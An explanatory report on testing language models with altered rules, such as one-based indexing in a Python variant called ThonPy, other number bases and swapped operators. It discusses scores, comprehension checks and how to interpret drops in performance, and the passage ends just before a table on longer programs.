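# Altered Rules in Programming, Logic and Games as Tests of Language Models

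## What is a counterfactual variant, and what is a drop in score meant to show?

In the programming language Python, the expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives the letter u. The number in brackets is a position in the string, and Python counts positions from zero, so q is at position 0 and u is at position 4. If Python counted from one, as MATLAB and R do, the same expression would give t. Either way, the task is to read the number, count along the string and report the letter, and only the starting number of the count differs.

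One way to test a large language model is to take a task that it does well, change one of the task's rules, state the new rule in the prompt (the text that the model receives) and measure how much worse the model does. The usual version of the task, with the rules that most written text assumes, is the default condition. The altered version is a counterfactual variant. The drop is the default score minus the counterfactual score, in percentage points, so a model that gets 90% of the ordinary questions right and 60% of the altered ones shows a drop of 30 points. Researchers care about the drop because it may show whether the model reaches its right answers by a method that still works when the rules change or in a way that works only under the usual rules.

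### Why researchers infer procedures from behaviour

A language model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. It writes an answer by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, which gives the model most of its knowledge, a training algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. However the model handles `"qrstu"[4]`, it learned to do so by predicting text in which Python counts from zero, not from an indexing rule that someone programmed. Pretraining therefore leaves the model with a prior, an expectation of what a symbol, word or rule means.

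Such training could produce at least two different procedures. One counts along the string from whatever starting point the language uses. The other always starts from zero, or relies in part on stored answers to expressions that recur in the training text. Both give u on ordinary Python. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

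Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to remedy this by looking inside the model, has run into several obstacles. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and that the computation behind a complex behaviour may be spread across many parts of the network. The work also requires access to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, which outsiders often lack. Even with access, progress has been uneven. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, unlike the task of following an arbitrary program to its output.

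That leaves behaviour, which is indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a term from social science and treats a model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines a test as having construct validity if it measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Ordinary Python questions are a poor test of a general grasp of indexing, since both of the procedures above answer them correctly. The counterfactual variant is meant to be a better test, because when told to count from one, the general procedure gives t and the zero-bound one still gives u.

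### Tasks, worlds and the inference from a drop

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write a task as a function f_w: X → Y, which maps an input x to an output y under a world w. The world is the set of rules that apply to the task. For Python, these include where indexing starts and which operators take precedence; for arithmetic, they include the number base. The default world is the set of rules that most instances of the task in text corpora follow, and a counterfactual world changes one or more of them. In the opening example, f evaluates an expression and x is `"qrstu"[4]`, so f_w(x) is u in the default world and t in the counterfactual one.

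The model has its own version of the function, which the researchers can observe only through its answers:

h(f, w, x) = the answer y to which the model gives the highest probability, given one piece of prompt that states the task and input and another that states the world.

Conventional tests vary the questions, x, while keeping the rules, w, fixed. They are prone to contamination, because pretraining data covers so much of the web that it may already include the supposedly new questions. Wu and colleagues vary w instead. This catches failures that new questions miss, since a model can handle a string it has never seen and still be unable to count from any number but zero.

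A "counterfactual" condition here is one that departs from the default. Such conditions may still appear in pretraining text, and some are rarer than others. Bases 8 and 16 are probably more common in text than bases 9 and 11, and all four models in the study added better in bases 8 and 16.

"Counterfactual" also has a narrower sense in the study of causation. Answering a counterfactual question in this sense means starting from something that happened, inferring the hidden circumstances behind it (a step called abduction), changing one factor and working out what would have followed. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses this sense and classes questions without the abduction step as interventions. A changed indexing rule is an intervention under this definition, and Wu and colleagues informally compare their method to an intervention in a causal model. In the coding tests in *Executable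 Counterfactuals*, models such as o4-mini were close to perfect on interventions but got less than half of the strict counterfactuals right, so scores from the two kinds of test should not be compared directly.

A model with a general procedure applies the rule given in the prompt, so its scores in the default and altered worlds should be similar. If its procedure works only in the default world, the score should fall when the world changes. Researchers therefore conclude from a large drop that the model's success in the default world rested at least partly on a procedure that works only there.

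In base ten, 59 + 37 is 96, but in base eleven it is 95, because nine plus seven is one eleven with five left over. Wu and colleagues set 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Outside base ten, they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base ten would score zero. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 100% in base ten, 38.4% in base eleven and 23.4% in base nine when it answered without written working. A fully general adder's score should not drop that far, but GPT-4 still scored above zero. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum, along which a model can do some of each.

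Memorization, the usual name for what lies at the reciting end, includes both stored answers and procedures that work only under the default condition. For example, an addition routine might work for any two numbers in base ten, even numbers that never appeared in training, and give wrong answers in base nine. Most people would not call that routine memorized, but a drop in score alone cannot show whether a model used it or recalled a stored answer.

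The inference depends on one condition, equal difficulty: f_w(x) must be about as hard to work out in the counterfactual world as in the default one. A perfectly general procedure also makes more mistakes when there is more work to do, so a drop on a harder variant would say little about memorization. Wu and colleagues chose their bases with this in mind and still concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. One could argue that base eleven is harder than base ten because it has an extra digit, and that base nine is harder because its sums run to more digits on average. (Other rival explanations of a drop raise separate problems.)

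The absence of a drop is also weaker evidence than it seems. If pretraining text contains many examples of the supposedly unusual condition, a model can do well on the variant through memorization, just as it does on the default.

Researchers still draw this inference with newer models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models of 7 and 3 billion parameters after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. Their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% on questions with counterfactual premises. The paper takes this as a sign that models recite what they know instead of reasoning from the new premise, and it cites the models' written reasoning in support. This extra evidence is useful because the drop alone would justify that interpretation only if the two sets of questions were equally hard.

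### The comprehension check

A model might also fail a variant because it skipped or misread the new rule, in which case its wrong answers reveal little about whether it could have worked under that rule. Wu and colleagues therefore pair each variant with a comprehension check, a much simpler task g_w that uses the same description of the counterfactual world. The check must have different answers in the original and counterfactual worlds, or a model could pass it while ignoring the change. For number bases, the task is to give the next number. In base eleven, where A stands for ten, the number after 11A is 120, and a model that gets such items right can tell when to carry.

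The expression `"qrstu"[4]` is one of these checks. It comes from the study's programming tasks, which use ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that lists, tuples and strings are indexed from one.

A drop in score can mean different things depending on whether the model passes the check. GPT-4 got 90% of the next-number questions right in base nine but only 23.4% of the additions, so it evidently understood the rule but could not reliably use it to add. The result for Anthropic's Claude is harder to interpret. Its score fell from 99.8% in base ten to 0.2% in base nine, but it passed only 47.5% of the base-nine checks, so it may have failed partly because it misunderstood the prompt. Wu and colleagues still regard drops of this size as strong evidence. They add that a model which passes the check under default rules and fails it under new ones already shows signs of being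 overfitted to the default. That is fair, but failing the check is evidence of trouble adopting a rule, which is a different problem from trouble computing with it.

The check is rough, partly because its designers relied on intuition to decide what counts as simpler. The ThonPy version requires a model to evaluate a short piece of code, so a low score may understate how well the model understood the instruction. A model that scores well by indexing one short string correctly may still revert to zero-based indexing halfway through a longer program.

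### Deep changes and relabellings

Some rule changes affect the whole computation, while others can be undone at the start. How much we can conclude from a score depends partly on which kind of change the test uses.

A model cannot handle ThonPy's one-based indexing by subtracting one from every index and then treating the program as ordinary Python. Python also uses square brackets for dictionaries, which look values up by key and have no positions to shift, so `{0: 7, 1: 8, 2: 9}[1]` still gives 8 in ThonPy. The model therefore has to identify the type of object each time brackets appear. Negative indices also keep their old meaning, while the built-in functions `range` and `enumerate` start from one by default. A change of number base has similarly widespread effects, since it alters the point at which every column carries.

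A model could sometimes solve a counterfactual variant by converting it back to the original problem. Wu and colleagues give the example of an argument with nine premises about dogs, in which "dogs" is replaced with "headphones" throughout. The premises become absurd, but the logic does not change. A model could notice the substitution, put the dogs back and solve the original, perhaps one it has stored from pretraining. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a shortcut helps to explain the rather high counterfactual scores on their logic task, and they found no good way to forbid it. In a drawing task, where the model had to draw objects upside down or turned, they banned the built-in functions that would have done the turning. The same shortcut could work, at least in principle, for an operator swap in which plus means minus and minus means plus, because a model could exchange the symbols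 and calculate as usual.

A small drop in score on a relabelled task is weak evidence that the model has a general procedure, because it could have translated the task back to the default version. A large drop is more surprising on a relabelling than on a deep change, because that translation would have been easy.

### The 2023 study and how to read its scores

The study covered 11 tasks, from addition to guitar chords. This report considers only the programming and logic tasks, chess and the card game SET. The study tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. All four were closed, and the researchers had no information about their size, architecture or pretraining. Newer systems have long since replaced them, so the scores don't describe current models. Overall, the models scored consistently lower on the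 counterfactual variants, but usually still above chance.

The chance level is the score that guessing would earn. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions it is 50%; on a task with a free-form numerical answer it is close to zero. The same drop can mean very different things against these two backgrounds, and one way to allow for that is to compute the share retained:

share retained = (counterfactual score − chance) / (default score − chance)

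In the earlier example, where the score falls from 90% to 60%, the model keeps 60/90, or about 67%, of its default performance if guessing would score 0%. If guessing would score 50%, the model keeps only 10/40, or 25%, of its advantage over guessing.

How the model answers also affects the score. It can answer directly or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Wu and colleagues ran nearly all their tasks both ways, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt to get a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, more than a year after the models in the study.

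## What happens when Python counts from one?

Wu and colleagues ran two tests in ThonPy, their version of Python that counts from one. A model works out what a finished program prints in the execution test and writes a program in the generation test. Both tests draw on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. Each problem has a description of a function, a correct solution and test cases that pair inputs with expected outputs.

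### The rules of ThonPy

The ThonPy prompt opened with a description of the language and ten lines of examples. In ThonPy, methods that take or return a position also count from one, so `[7, 8, 9].index(8)` returns 2 instead of Python's 1.

A slice takes a run of elements from a sequence. In ThonPy, as in Python, it stops before the position given after the colon. In ThonPy, `"abc"[:2]` starts at position 1 and stops before position 2, so it gives "a". Python starts at position 0 and gives "ab". To get all of `[7, 8, 9]` with a slice of this form, a ThonPy programmer has to write `[:4]`.

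The function `range`, which produces the numbers that a loop runs through, also starts from 1 unless the program supplies a lower bound, and it still stops before its upper bound. `range(2)` therefore yields only 1, while in Python it yields 0 and 1. When both bounds are given, as in `range(2, 4)`, both languages yield 2 and 3. In Python, one of the most common lines, `for i in range(len(lst))`, normally visits every element of a list. On a list of four elements in ThonPy, `i` takes the values 1, 2 and 3, so the loop misses the last element.

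Suppose a function returns `lst[len(lst)//2]`, where `//` divides and rounds down. Given `[3, 5, 7, 9]`, it computes 4 // 2 = 2 and returns the element at index 2. That is the third element, 7, in standard Python, but the second, 5, under one-based indexing.

In this case, subtracting one from the index gives the right answer, since `lst[1]` is 5 in Python. The trick fails if it is applied to every pair of brackets, because dictionary keys do not shift and negative indices keep their Python meaning. Subtracting one from the index in `lst[-1]`, for example, would fetch the second-to-last element instead of the last. A correct translation into Python is possible, but it must account for the type of each object, the sign of each index and the changed behaviour of `range`.

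### Predicting what a program prints

For the execution test, Wu and colleagues set aside four programs that did not suit the format, then removed every test case in which a program accesses position 0, which does not exist in ThonPy. That left 150 programs with 969 test cases. They scored the models only on the 113 cases whose outputs differ between the two conventions, because a model could ignore the new rule and still get the others right. A model that correctly ran every program as ordinary Python would score 100% in the default condition and zero in ThonPy.

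They also deleted each function's docstring, the description that Python programmers write at its top, and renamed every function `function`. Changing the indexing can change what a program does, which would make the old description false. Given `[3, 5, 7]`, the function in the example above computes the index 3 // 2 = 1, which is the middle element in Python but the first in ThonPy. A docstring saying that the function returns the middle element would have led the model toward the wrong answer.

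PaLM-2 did not take part, because its limit on output length cut off most of its answers. The other three models gave these results, in per cent:

| Model and way of answering | Python | ThonPy | Drop (points) | Check in Python | Check in ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4, direct | 58.4 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 54.0 | 10.6 | 43.4 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
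| GPT-3.5, direct | 39.8 | 9.7 | 30.1 | 97.1 | 21.3 |
| Claude, chain of thought | 36.3 | 6.2 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 37.3 |
| Claude, direct | 35.4 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 96.5 | 31.1 |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 83 of the 113 cases right in Python and 28 in ThonPy. With so few cases, each score has a sampling error of roughly eight percentage points either way, and more if cases from the same program tend to succeed or fail together. The drop is far too large for sampling error to explain.

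Claude's score fell by the fewest points only because its default score was lower. If guessing would score close to zero, Claude with a chain of thought kept about 17% of its default performance and GPT-4 kept about 34%.

The comprehension checks were in the same prompts as the programs. Five short expressions, such as `"qrs"[:2]`, `[4, 5, 6].pop(2)` and `list(range(3))`, followed each of the 150 programs, making 750 checks in total. In the same answers where GPT-4 with a chain of thought got most of the test cases wrong, it got about nine in ten checks right, so it could apply the rule to a single expression.

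GPT-3.5 with a chain of thought passed about a quarter of the ThonPy checks and Claude passed a little over a third, although both passed most of the same checks in ordinary Python. They mostly failed to adopt one-based indexing, so only GPT-4's drop is good evidence about what happens after a model adopts the rule.

Even GPT-4 could have passed the check without understanding one-based indexing. The prompt includes `"abc"[:2]` and `"abcde"[4]` as examples, with their answers, and the check asks for `"qrs"[:2]` and `"qrstu"[4]`, so a model could get these right by copying the pattern.

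A success rate of 91% on single expressions also leaves room for many errors in a longer program. If GPT-4 handled each step involving an index correctly 91% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete eleven such steps without an error about 35% of the time. That is close to the share of its default performance that it actually kept. This calculation is rough, and many HumanEval programs need fewer steps. Still, GPT-4 could have had a one-based procedure and shown a drop of this size because it kept going back to counting from zero. It was right 99.7% of the time on the Python checks, so its errors are a sign of how strongly it expected Python to count from zero.

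### Writing a program that works

The generation test uses the measure pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a problem passes all its test cases. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 attempts per problem. If c of them pass, the estimate for that problem is c/50, and the model's score is the average over all problems. They also report pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts passes, for which the standard estimate is

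pass@10 = 1 − C(50 − c, 10) / C(50, 10),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that passes with 5 of its 50 attempts has a pass@1 of 10% on that problem and a pass@10 of about 69%.

The pass@1 scores, again in per cent, depend heavily on which problems they include:

| Model | All 164: Python | All 164: ThonPy | Drop | The 53: Python | The 53: ThonPy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
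| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 19.2 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8 | 41.8 | 32.0 | 68.9 | 25.1 | 43.8 |
| Claude | 53.7 | 39.6 | 14.1 | 47.6 | 15.7 | 31.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 27.3 | 20.8 | 6.5 | 29.2 | 7.4 | 21.8 |

The 53 problems are those whose reference solution fails its test cases under one-based indexing. Ordinary Python code can pass the other 111, so a model may solve them without accounting for the change. The 53 problems therefore give a fairer measure of the new rule's effect than the full set, where GPT-4's 19-point drop understates it by more than half.

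On the other 111 problems, whose scores follow by subtraction, GPT-4 fell from about 90% in Python to 81% in ThonPy, and GPT-3.5 from about 76% to 50%, even though the reference solutions work equally well in both languages. The models may have written solutions that use indexing where the reference solution does not, or changed code that would have worked as it was. Either way, much of GPT-3.5's difficulty with ThonPy arose on problems it could have solved by writing ordinary Python.

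One problem in Wu and colleagues' paper shows what a correct adaptation involves. The function `add` must sum the even elements at odd indices, and in the example given, `[4, 2, 6, 7]` yields 2. The Python solution uses `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which covers positions 1 and 3. These hold 2 and 7, and only the 2 is even. In ThonPy, those positions hold 4 and 6, so the same code returns 10. To return 2, a ThonPy program has to change both bounds, using `range(2, len(lst) + 1, 2)`.

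The same problem exposes a flaw in the generation test. Its ThonPy prompt kept the original example and the original wording, "odd indices". In ThonPy the odd indices of that list hold 4 and 6, so the answer should be 10 according to the description but 2 according to the example. A model that applied one-based counting to both the description and the code would fail the test. Other HumanEval descriptions that mention positions may contain the same conflict. The execution test avoids it because it omits the descriptions.

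When generating code, a model can also often avoid referring to list positions by writing `for x in lst`, which works the same way in both languages. It has no such option in execution. That may be one reason why GPT-4 kept 49% of its default score on the 53 problems but only 32% in execution, where it also answered without a chain of thought. The test's two weaknesses affect scores in opposite directions, and the published results do not show which has the larger effect.

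When GPT-4 had ten attempts at each of the 53 problems, it solved 64.9% in ThonPy and 93.3% in Python, which narrowed the gap from 42 points to 28. GPT-4 could therefore write correct ThonPy for many problems on which it usually failed. This suggests that it had some command of one-based indexing but a strong habit of not using it. Wu and colleagues did not run separate comprehension checks for generation, since both tests describe ThonPy in the same words. The generation test used no chain of thought, so the relevant comprehension score is the 78.1% that GPT-4 achieved when answering directly.

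### Why experience with MATLAB and R did not prevent the drop

Wu and colleagues considered one-based indexing a fair test because MATLAB and R also use it. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, but the data almost certainly included a lot of code in both languages, so a lack of exposure to one-based indexing is very unlikely to explain GPT-4's failure.

A likelier explanation is that GPT-4 learned indexing separately for each language and came to associate Python-like code with counting from zero, so what it learned from MATLAB and R would not have carried over reliably. A ThonPy program looks exactly like a Python program, and only the instructions before it indicate that counting starts at one. A person who knows both Python and R would probably need a moment to adjust, then combine Python's syntax with R's one-based indexing. GPT-4 did this for single expressions but mostly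 failed to do it throughout whole programs.

The experiment cannot establish why GPT-4's score dropped in ThonPy, because it includes no scores in MATLAB or R, which count from one. If researchers translated the 113 cases into R and GPT-4 scored about 70%, they would conclude that it can count from one but does so reliably only when the syntax calls for it. A score near 25% would suggest that it is weak at one-based indexing in any language, perhaps because it was trained on much less R than Python.

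ThonPy also differs from real languages that count from one. In MATLAB and R, the range `1:2` includes its upper end, so it selects the first two elements of a sequence, whereas `[:2]` in ThonPy selects only the first. The index -1 means everything except the first element in R, but the last element in ThonPy. A model that carried over all of R's indexing conventions would therefore make mistakes, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them from the mistakes of a model that counted from zero. Wu and colleagues released the models' responses, so researchers could count how many wrong answers match what Python would have printed. A high proportion would be much more direct evidence of counting from zero than the drop in accuracy.

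### Tests on newer models

A limited search of preprints found no study that tests a model from 2025 or 2026 on the same programs with both zero-based and one-based indexing, so this report cannot compare GPT-4's drop with a newer model's. Researchers have continued to alter programming languages' rules in other ways. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) supplies a language's formal rules in the prompt, and in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a plus sign can mean subtraction.

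*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a repetition, with 981 HumanEval execution cases in a collection of 11 datasets. The model has to predict what a program would return if Python switched to one-based indexing. It receives the correct answers to the earlier stages of the problem, including which condition has changed. The researchers score its prediction by F1, which combines how much of an answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains. GPT-5 scored 71.5, OpenAI's o4-mini-high 66.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.4, while Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score, 41.2.

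GPT-5's 71.5 and GPT-4's 24.8 measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a great advance. Yang and colleagues do not report how well the models predict outputs under ordinary indexing, so there is no default score from which to calculate a drop. They do report how well models identify the original outcome from information they already have, and GPT-5 scored 67.4 on that. But picking out a stated outcome is a different task from running a program, so subtracting one score from the other would be meaningless.

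The choice of cases is also a problem. The example Yang and colleagues print is a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The answer is True under both conventions, so a model that ignored the new rule would still get it right. Wu and colleagues found that 856 of their 969 cases had the same answer under both conventions, and excluded them from the score. If Yang and colleagues' later dataset has a similar mix, most of GPT-5's score comes from cases that do not test one-based indexing.

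*The Path Not Taken* (2026) cannot supply the missing default scores for these models either. It tests GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4, among others, on predicting the outputs of HumanEval programs, but the programs are in ordinary Python. In its "counterfactual" task, the model must reason backward through a program.

Rerunning the ThonPy execution test would take little work, since Wu and colleagues published their code. But it would need new programs, because the old prompts and responses have been online since 2023 and a newer model may have been trained on them.

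## What happens when names and operators change meaning?

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. The statement `len, print = print, len` swaps two of them, so `print` now returns an object's length and `len` displays the object. After that line, a function that prints the length of `x` has to call `len(print(x))`. A programmer can undo this change, unlike ThonPy's, by swapping the two names wherever they occur.

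### Swapped names in Python

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test from 1,000 Python functions from public GitHub repositories. Each prompt contained a statement that swapped two built-in names, followed by the first line of a function and its docstring. One possible completion was the original body, which the swap had made wrong, and the other was the same body with the two names exchanged, which was now correct. A model passed an item if it gave the correct body the higher probability.

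The test covered several families of models from OpenAI, Meta, Salesforce and Google. Every model scored zero because it assigned a higher probability to the wrong body on every item. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the errors were systematic. The models strongly associated `len` and `print` with their usual meanings, and one line at the top of the prompt was not enough to override that.

In some families, larger models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Accuracy could not fall below zero, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the models' confidence in the wrong answer with a loss, which grows as a model gives the wrong body more of the probability. The correlation between the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of this loss was 0.97 for OpenAI's first GPT-3 models and 0.94 for Meta's OPT family. Larger models probably did worse because they are better at predicting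 ordinary Python, in which `print(len(x))` is common and `len(print(x))` almost never appears. Salesforce's CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed little change with size. OpenAI's Codex models improved with size, but the researchers had only two sizes of Codex to compare, and few sizes of any other family.

The chat models' developers did not let outsiders see the probabilities, so the researchers showed each model both versions of a function in one message and asked which was correct. Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. In a few conversations with GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the researchers also hinted at the solution over several turns, without success.

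These results show how strong the models' priors were, but the study has no default condition, so we cannot calculate a drop in the sense used here. Comparing probabilities is also a harsh test, because the wrong body is real code that may have been in the training data, while probably nobody has ever written the right one. A model could therefore favour the wrong body partly because it memorized that function. Without a comprehension check, we also cannot tell whether the models understood the swap statement at all. All the models are now several generations old.

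### A small language with its rules in the prompt

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has both a default condition and a comprehension check. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses C\*, a small programming language that looks like C but has only whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if`, `while` and a few other commands. The prompt contains a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it. The model has to give the final value of every variable, and its answer counts as correct only if all of them are right.

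A formal rule describes one step of a computation. The rule for completing an addition looks roughly like this, leaving out the parts that record the program's current state:

v3 = v1 + v2
────────────
v1 + v2 → v3

The line above the bar is a condition, and the line below it is the step it permits. Here, if v3 is the sum of the numbers v1 and v2, the expression `v1 + v2` may be replaced with v3. If the two sides are not yet numbers, other rules apply first. To evaluate `a + b`, for example, one rule looks up `a`, another looks up `b`, and then the addition rule applies.

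This style of definition is called small-step semantics, and C\* needs 78 such rules. The researchers also defined C\* in the K framework, a notation that handles more of the intermediate work automatically and needs only 36 rules. Both sets describe the same language, so a correct program gives the same result under either.

The language has two altered versions. In the operator swap, plus and minus exchange meanings, as do multiplication and division, "less than" and "greater than", "equal" and "not equal", and the symbols for "and" and "or". The symbol replacement writes operators and keywords such as `while` with characters from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language. The rules define what each character does, and the rewritten program does exactly what the original did.

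The following program shows what the swap does:

```
a = 6;
b = 2;
c = a + b;
if (c > a) { c = c * b; }
```

By default, c becomes 8, which is greater than 6, so the program multiplies it by 2 and ends with c at 16. Under the swap, the third line subtracts and sets c to 4. The condition now tests whether c is less than a, which it is, so the last line divides 4 by 2 and c ends at 2.

A model has to apply all three operators correctly to reach 2. If it applies the other changes but reads `>` in the usual way, it skips the last step and answers 4. If it misses only the change to `+`, or only the change to `*`, it answers 8. A model that ignores the swap completely still gets a and b right, but it gets no credit for the program because c is wrong.

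### Operator swap against symbol replacement

The researchers tested 11 models, four of them both with and without a chain of thought. The simplest set contains 162 programs that people adapted from solutions to coding problems. Their median length is 19 lines. Random strings replace the original variable names, so models cannot infer a program's purpose from a name like `sum`. The table shows the percentage of these programs for which selected models predicted the whole final state correctly.

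| Model | K: default | K: swap | K: replacement | Small-step: default | Small-step: swap | Small-step: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, direct | 29 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
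| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Llama is the only model in the table that is not a reasoning model. With a chain of thought and the K rules, it lost 72 points under the swap and 19 under the replacement, while GPT-5-mini lost 20 and 5. Guessing would score close to zero, so Llama kept about 4% of its default performance under the swap and 75% under the replacement. Across all 11 models, both notations and both ways of answering, scores were lower under the swap than under the replacement in 29 of 30 comparisons.

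The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro with the K rules, which did better under the swap, but by only three points, or about five programs. With the small-step rules, the difference is reversed. On short programs, neither change lowered Gemini's score much. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better than most of those in the table.

Llama's results with and without a chain of thought show how misleading a drop in score can be. Under the swap with the K rules, its score fell by 25 points without a chain of thought and by 72 points with one. The drop was larger because the chain of thought made Llama much better at ordinary programs, while its score under the swapped rules barely changed (4% and 3%). On the replaced symbols, the chain of thought raised its score from 12% to 56%. Writing out the steps evidently helps a model keep track of a program, but the model will still get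 the wrong answer if it reads every plus sign as addition.

The default scores are also weaker evidence of rule-following than they may seem. GPT-5-mini got 100% of the programs right when the prompt contained no rules, and Llama with a chain of thought scored 75% both with and without the K rules. C\* is close enough to C that a model can run C\* programs from what it already knows. Only the altered versions require the model to use the rules in the prompt.

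### Why a conflict costs more than an unfamiliar symbol

The swap is harder for models than the replacement, even though it only exchanges a few familiar symbols, while the replacement introduces a page of characters that the model has rarely or never seen. One explanation is that the swap requires the model to override associations from its training. An unknown character has no strong associations to compete with the definition in the prompt. But the model strongly associates a plus sign with addition, and it has to override an association like this at every operator until the program ends.

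A translation into ordinary C is also easier to distinguish from the original program after a replacement, because only the translation uses the familiar operators. After a swap, both use the same operators, so `a - b` could be either the original code or the model's translation of `a + b`.

A second explanation is that some models never register the swap. A model can't interpret an unknown character without the rules. But a program with swapped operators looks normal, so a model that makes little use of the rules can still run it from start to finish. The scores of 2% and 3% fit this explanation fairly well. A model that registered the swap and only occasionally reverted to the ordinary meanings would still get many of the shortest programs right. A score near zero suggests that the model used the ordinary meanings almost everywhere.

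The benchmark's comprehension check had two versions. In one, the model read a plain-English description of a rule and chose the matching formal rule from five options. In the other, it did the reverse. Guessing would score 20%. Most models scored close to 100% in both notations, including on the swapped rules. The main exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored only about 80% to 90% when choosing a small-step rule and tended to confuse neighbouring rules for the same operator.

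This shows that the models could read the notation, but not that they detected the swap while running a program. Each question in the check points the model to a particular rule, whereas in the main task it has to pick out the relevant rule from dozens without help. A better check for this purpose would follow each program with a few single expressions, such as `5 + 2`, as Wu and colleagues did in ThonPy.

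A second task in the benchmark offers some evidence on this point. The model sees a single statement and has to list, in order, the numbers of the rules needed to run it, which it cannot do without consulting the rules. On this task, the swap was no longer the harder change. With the K rules, scores were lower under the replacement in eight of the fifteen comparisons and lower under the swap in five. Llama with a chain of thought fell from 69% to 46% under the swap and to 50% under the replacement.

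*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* interprets the drops on this task as further evidence that priors about symbols dominate. But unfamiliar symbols, which have no such priors, caused drops about as large, so a conflict with priors cannot fully explain them. The result better fits the idea that much of the swap's extra drop in the main task comes from models failing to look at the rules. It is not conclusive, because some of the statements, such as variable declarations, contain no swapped operator. o3-mini is a clear exception, scoring 65% under the swap and 84% under the replacement.

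The strangest result in the table is from QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its default score was 98% with both the K rules and the small-step rules, but under the swap it scored 71% with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules. Both sets of rules define the same swap. Chance does not explain the gap, because the model's scores varied by no more than about two points between repeated runs.

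The notation itself might explain QwQ's different results. The small-step rules, as printed, use the same kind of plus sign for the symbol in the program and for the operation it stands for. The K rules use `+Int` for the operation, which may make a swap easier to spot. But o3-mini scored 63% with the small-step rules and 41% with the K rules, so this cannot be true of every model. Whatever the cause, a researcher who had tested QwQ with only one notation would have concluded, depending on which one, either that it copes fairly well with a swap or that it fails almost completely.

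### Are the unfamiliar characters too hard to read?

The replacement may have its own flaw, because it makes the text longer for a model. A model reads text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and a rare character may take up several. In the human-written programs, the replacement raised the median length from 81 tokens to 142. If the longer text made the programs harder, part of the drop in performance under the replacement would come from the choice of alphabet.

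To test this, the researchers reran the task with new symbols that each take up one token in GPT-4o-mini. The model's scores fell, though they should have risen if the extra tokens had been the problem. With the small-step rules, they fell from 8.4% to 7.0% when the model answered directly and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it used a chain of thought. With the K rules, they fell from 8.2% to 6.2% for direct answers and from 18.1% to 16.9% with a chain of thought.

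So the number of tokens does not seem to matter much, at least for this model. But GPT-4o-mini was one of the weakest in the study, and its direct scores were already so low that they could hardly have fallen further. Its chain-of-thought scores on the original characters also differ, without explanation, from the study's main results: 18.1% in this experiment against 38% with the K rules, and 21.8% against 27% with the small-step rules. The comparison within the experiment may still be sound, but this discrepancy is larger than any effect of the tokens.

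### Longer programs

Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores under the swap did not survive on harder programs. The benchmark has two other sets. One contains programs that a language model translated from C++ solutions to competition problems. The other comes from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs and that engineers normally use to test compilers. These are Gemini's scores with the K rules:

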